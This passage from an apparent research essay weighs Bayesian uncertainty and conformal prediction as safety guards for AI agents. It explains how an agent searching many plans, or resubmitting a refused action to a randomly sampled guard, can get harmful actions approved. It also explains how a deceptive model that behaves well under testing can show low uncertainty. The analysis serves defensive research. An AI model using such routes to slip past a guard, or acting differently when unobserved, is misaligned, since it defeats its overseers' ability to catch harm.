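A guard or an agent can also be uncertain about what people want. Most reinforcement learning uses a single reward function, and an agent that optimizes it strongly may find actions that score well but nobody intended. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed treating the reward function a designer writes as evidence about the intended one. The agent then has a distribution over reward functions and can avoid actions that would get a very low reward under some plausible ones.

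For example, a robot can save 5 points by crossing a type of ground that was absent from its training. Its most probable reward function gives this ground a value of 0, so a robot that uses only that function takes the shortcut. If 10% of the posterior mass gives the ground a value of −100 and the rest gives it 0, the shortcut's expected value is 5 − 10 = −5, and a robot that averages over the posterior goes around.

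Human feedback is expensive, so the data often leave many reward functions possible. A distribution over them is a natural way to represent this uncertainty, but it must include a reward function that penalises the real harm. The agent misses the harm if the distribution is too narrow, and can do nothing if it covers every conceivable objection. Choosing a suitable distribution may be as hard as specifying the right reward function.

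### Searching for the guard's mistakes

Tests of a guard usually measure its errors on ordinary inputs, but an agent that searches for the best action the guard will allow proposes unusual ones. Suppose a guard misses one harmful plan in 1,000, and harmful plans offer higher rewards than safe ones. If the agent tries 1,000 different harmful plans and the guard's errors are independent, the chance that at least one plan passes is 63%. With 10,000 plans, it is more than 99.99%.

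Even if it intends no harm, an agent that keeps the highest-scoring plan that passes the guard will tend to select plans whose risk the guard underestimates. Bengio and colleagues therefore ask how to ensure that an agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. The attacks by Feng and colleagues and by Arce and colleagues exploited such errors in Bayesian image classifiers.

Random sampling can also let an agent get a refused action approved by resubmitting it. In the earlier example, 64 sampled networks miss the harmful 1% on 53% of attempts. If the guard draws new networks each time, an agent that submits the same action three times has an 89% chance of getting it through at least once. A guard should therefore store its refusals or reuse the same samples.

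### Error rates on the cases a system answers

In selective prediction, a system declines some cases, and the useful measure is its error rate on the cases it answers together with its coverage, the share of cases it answers. Expected calibration error (ECE) alone does not give this error rate, and neither do the figures for the Hyper-V2X driving system.

Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors on 1,000 cases, and a doctor takes over the 200 cases with the highest uncertainty. If these include 80 of the errors, the classifier makes 20 errors on the remaining 800, an error rate of 2.5% at 80% coverage. Choosing the 200 cases at random would leave the error rate at about 10%.

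Declining more cases can raise the error rate among those answered. If all the sampled networks make the same 20 remaining errors, those errors may be among the 200 most confident predictions. Answering only those 200 cases would then raise the error rate back to 10%. A safety case should therefore report the error rate at the coverage the system will use, including the rate of the most harmful errors. The test results apply only to similar cases, because accuracy and uncertainty can both change under covariate shift.

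### What does conformal prediction guarantee?

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, turns any uncertainty score into a guarantee about how often errors occur. For a classifier with a target error rate of 5%, it works as follows:

1. Set aside 999 labelled examples that played no part in training.
2. Score each one by 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to its correct class.
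3. Sort the scores and take the 950th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new input, output every class whose score is at or below the threshold.

The resulting set of classes contains the correct one with at least 95% probability. The proof requires only that the new example and the 999 others are exchangeable, which means every ordering of them is equally likely. The new example's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it is among the 950 lowest with at least 95% probability.

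This guarantee doesn't depend on the prior, the likelihood or the quality of q. A poor q only makes the sets larger. A system can combine the two methods by computing the score from sampled networks and setting the threshold with conformal prediction.

However, the guarantee is an average over all cases, so it may not suit a system that acts on some cases and refers others. Suppose the system answers only when the prediction set contains exactly one class. In 500 of 1,000 cases, the set contains every class, so it always includes the correct one but doesn't narrow the choice. In the other 500, it contains one class, and that class is wrong 50 times. The sets include the correct class in 95% of all cases, but the system is wrong in 10% of the cases it answers.

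A guard can instead calibrate on harmful actions alone. To miss at most 0.1% of them, it needs at least 999 independent examples, and its threshold must be the lowest risk score among them. With 99 examples, the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is 1%. For catastrophes, there may be no real examples, and a guarantee based on simulated ones applies only if real cases resemble the simulations.

Exchangeability also fails when the cases change after calibration, as with a new hospital, a different camera or an agent that searches for actions with low risk scores. Even a correctly calibrated miss rate of 0.1% for ordinary harmful actions does not limit the miss rate for the plan an agent selects as the best of 1,000. A Bayesian guarantee can in principle cover such cases, because it does not require future inputs to resemble past ones. But it needs a prior and a posterior good enough to predict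 harm in situations that are missing from the data.

### Cost, composite systems and deception

Some objections to relying on Bayesian uncertainty would remain even with better approximations. One is that simpler methods, such as temperature scaling, often calibrate a model about as well with much less computation. Another is that Bayesian methods have tended to lag years behind the best ordinary models, which matters to an organisation under competitive pressure.

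Advanced AI systems may also consist of many parts, and well-calibrated uncertainty in each part does not guarantee well-calibrated uncertainty in the whole. Suppose a car's vision system correctly gives a 2% probability that a pedestrian is ahead, but passes on only its most probable answer, "road clear". The planner then correctly estimates a 0.01% collision risk for a clear road. If the car would certainly hit a pedestrian who was there, the true risk is about 2%, 200 times the planner's estimate.

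The most serious objection is that low reported uncertainty does not rule out deception. A model that behaves well during training and testing but pursues another goal when it detects that it is in use can fit the training data as well as an honest model. The difference between them, like the unused weight in the toy classifier, does not affect the likelihood. An exact posterior would give both kinds of model some probability, in proportion to the prior, and their disagreement could be a warning. But samples from a q centred on one deceptive solution would agree with each other, so the reported uncertainty would be low. Detecting such a model requires other evidence, such as an examination of its internal workings.

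These objections are strong reasons not to make Bayesian methods the main approach to AI safety, but weaker reasons to abandon the research. Current networks still struggle with unfamiliar inputs, small datasets and learning after deployment. If larger models do not overcome these problems, more explicitly Bayesian systems may become important, and a modest research effort would prepare for that possibility.

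Bayesian inference is already practical for a small classifier that reads a large model's internal activations, because it takes little computation at that scale. It can represent uncertainty about how to interpret those activations when there are few labelled examples. It cannot recover information that the activations lack, so the classifier is suitable as one warning signal among several. It could be allowed to stop an action or alert a person, but not to approve a dangerous action on its own.
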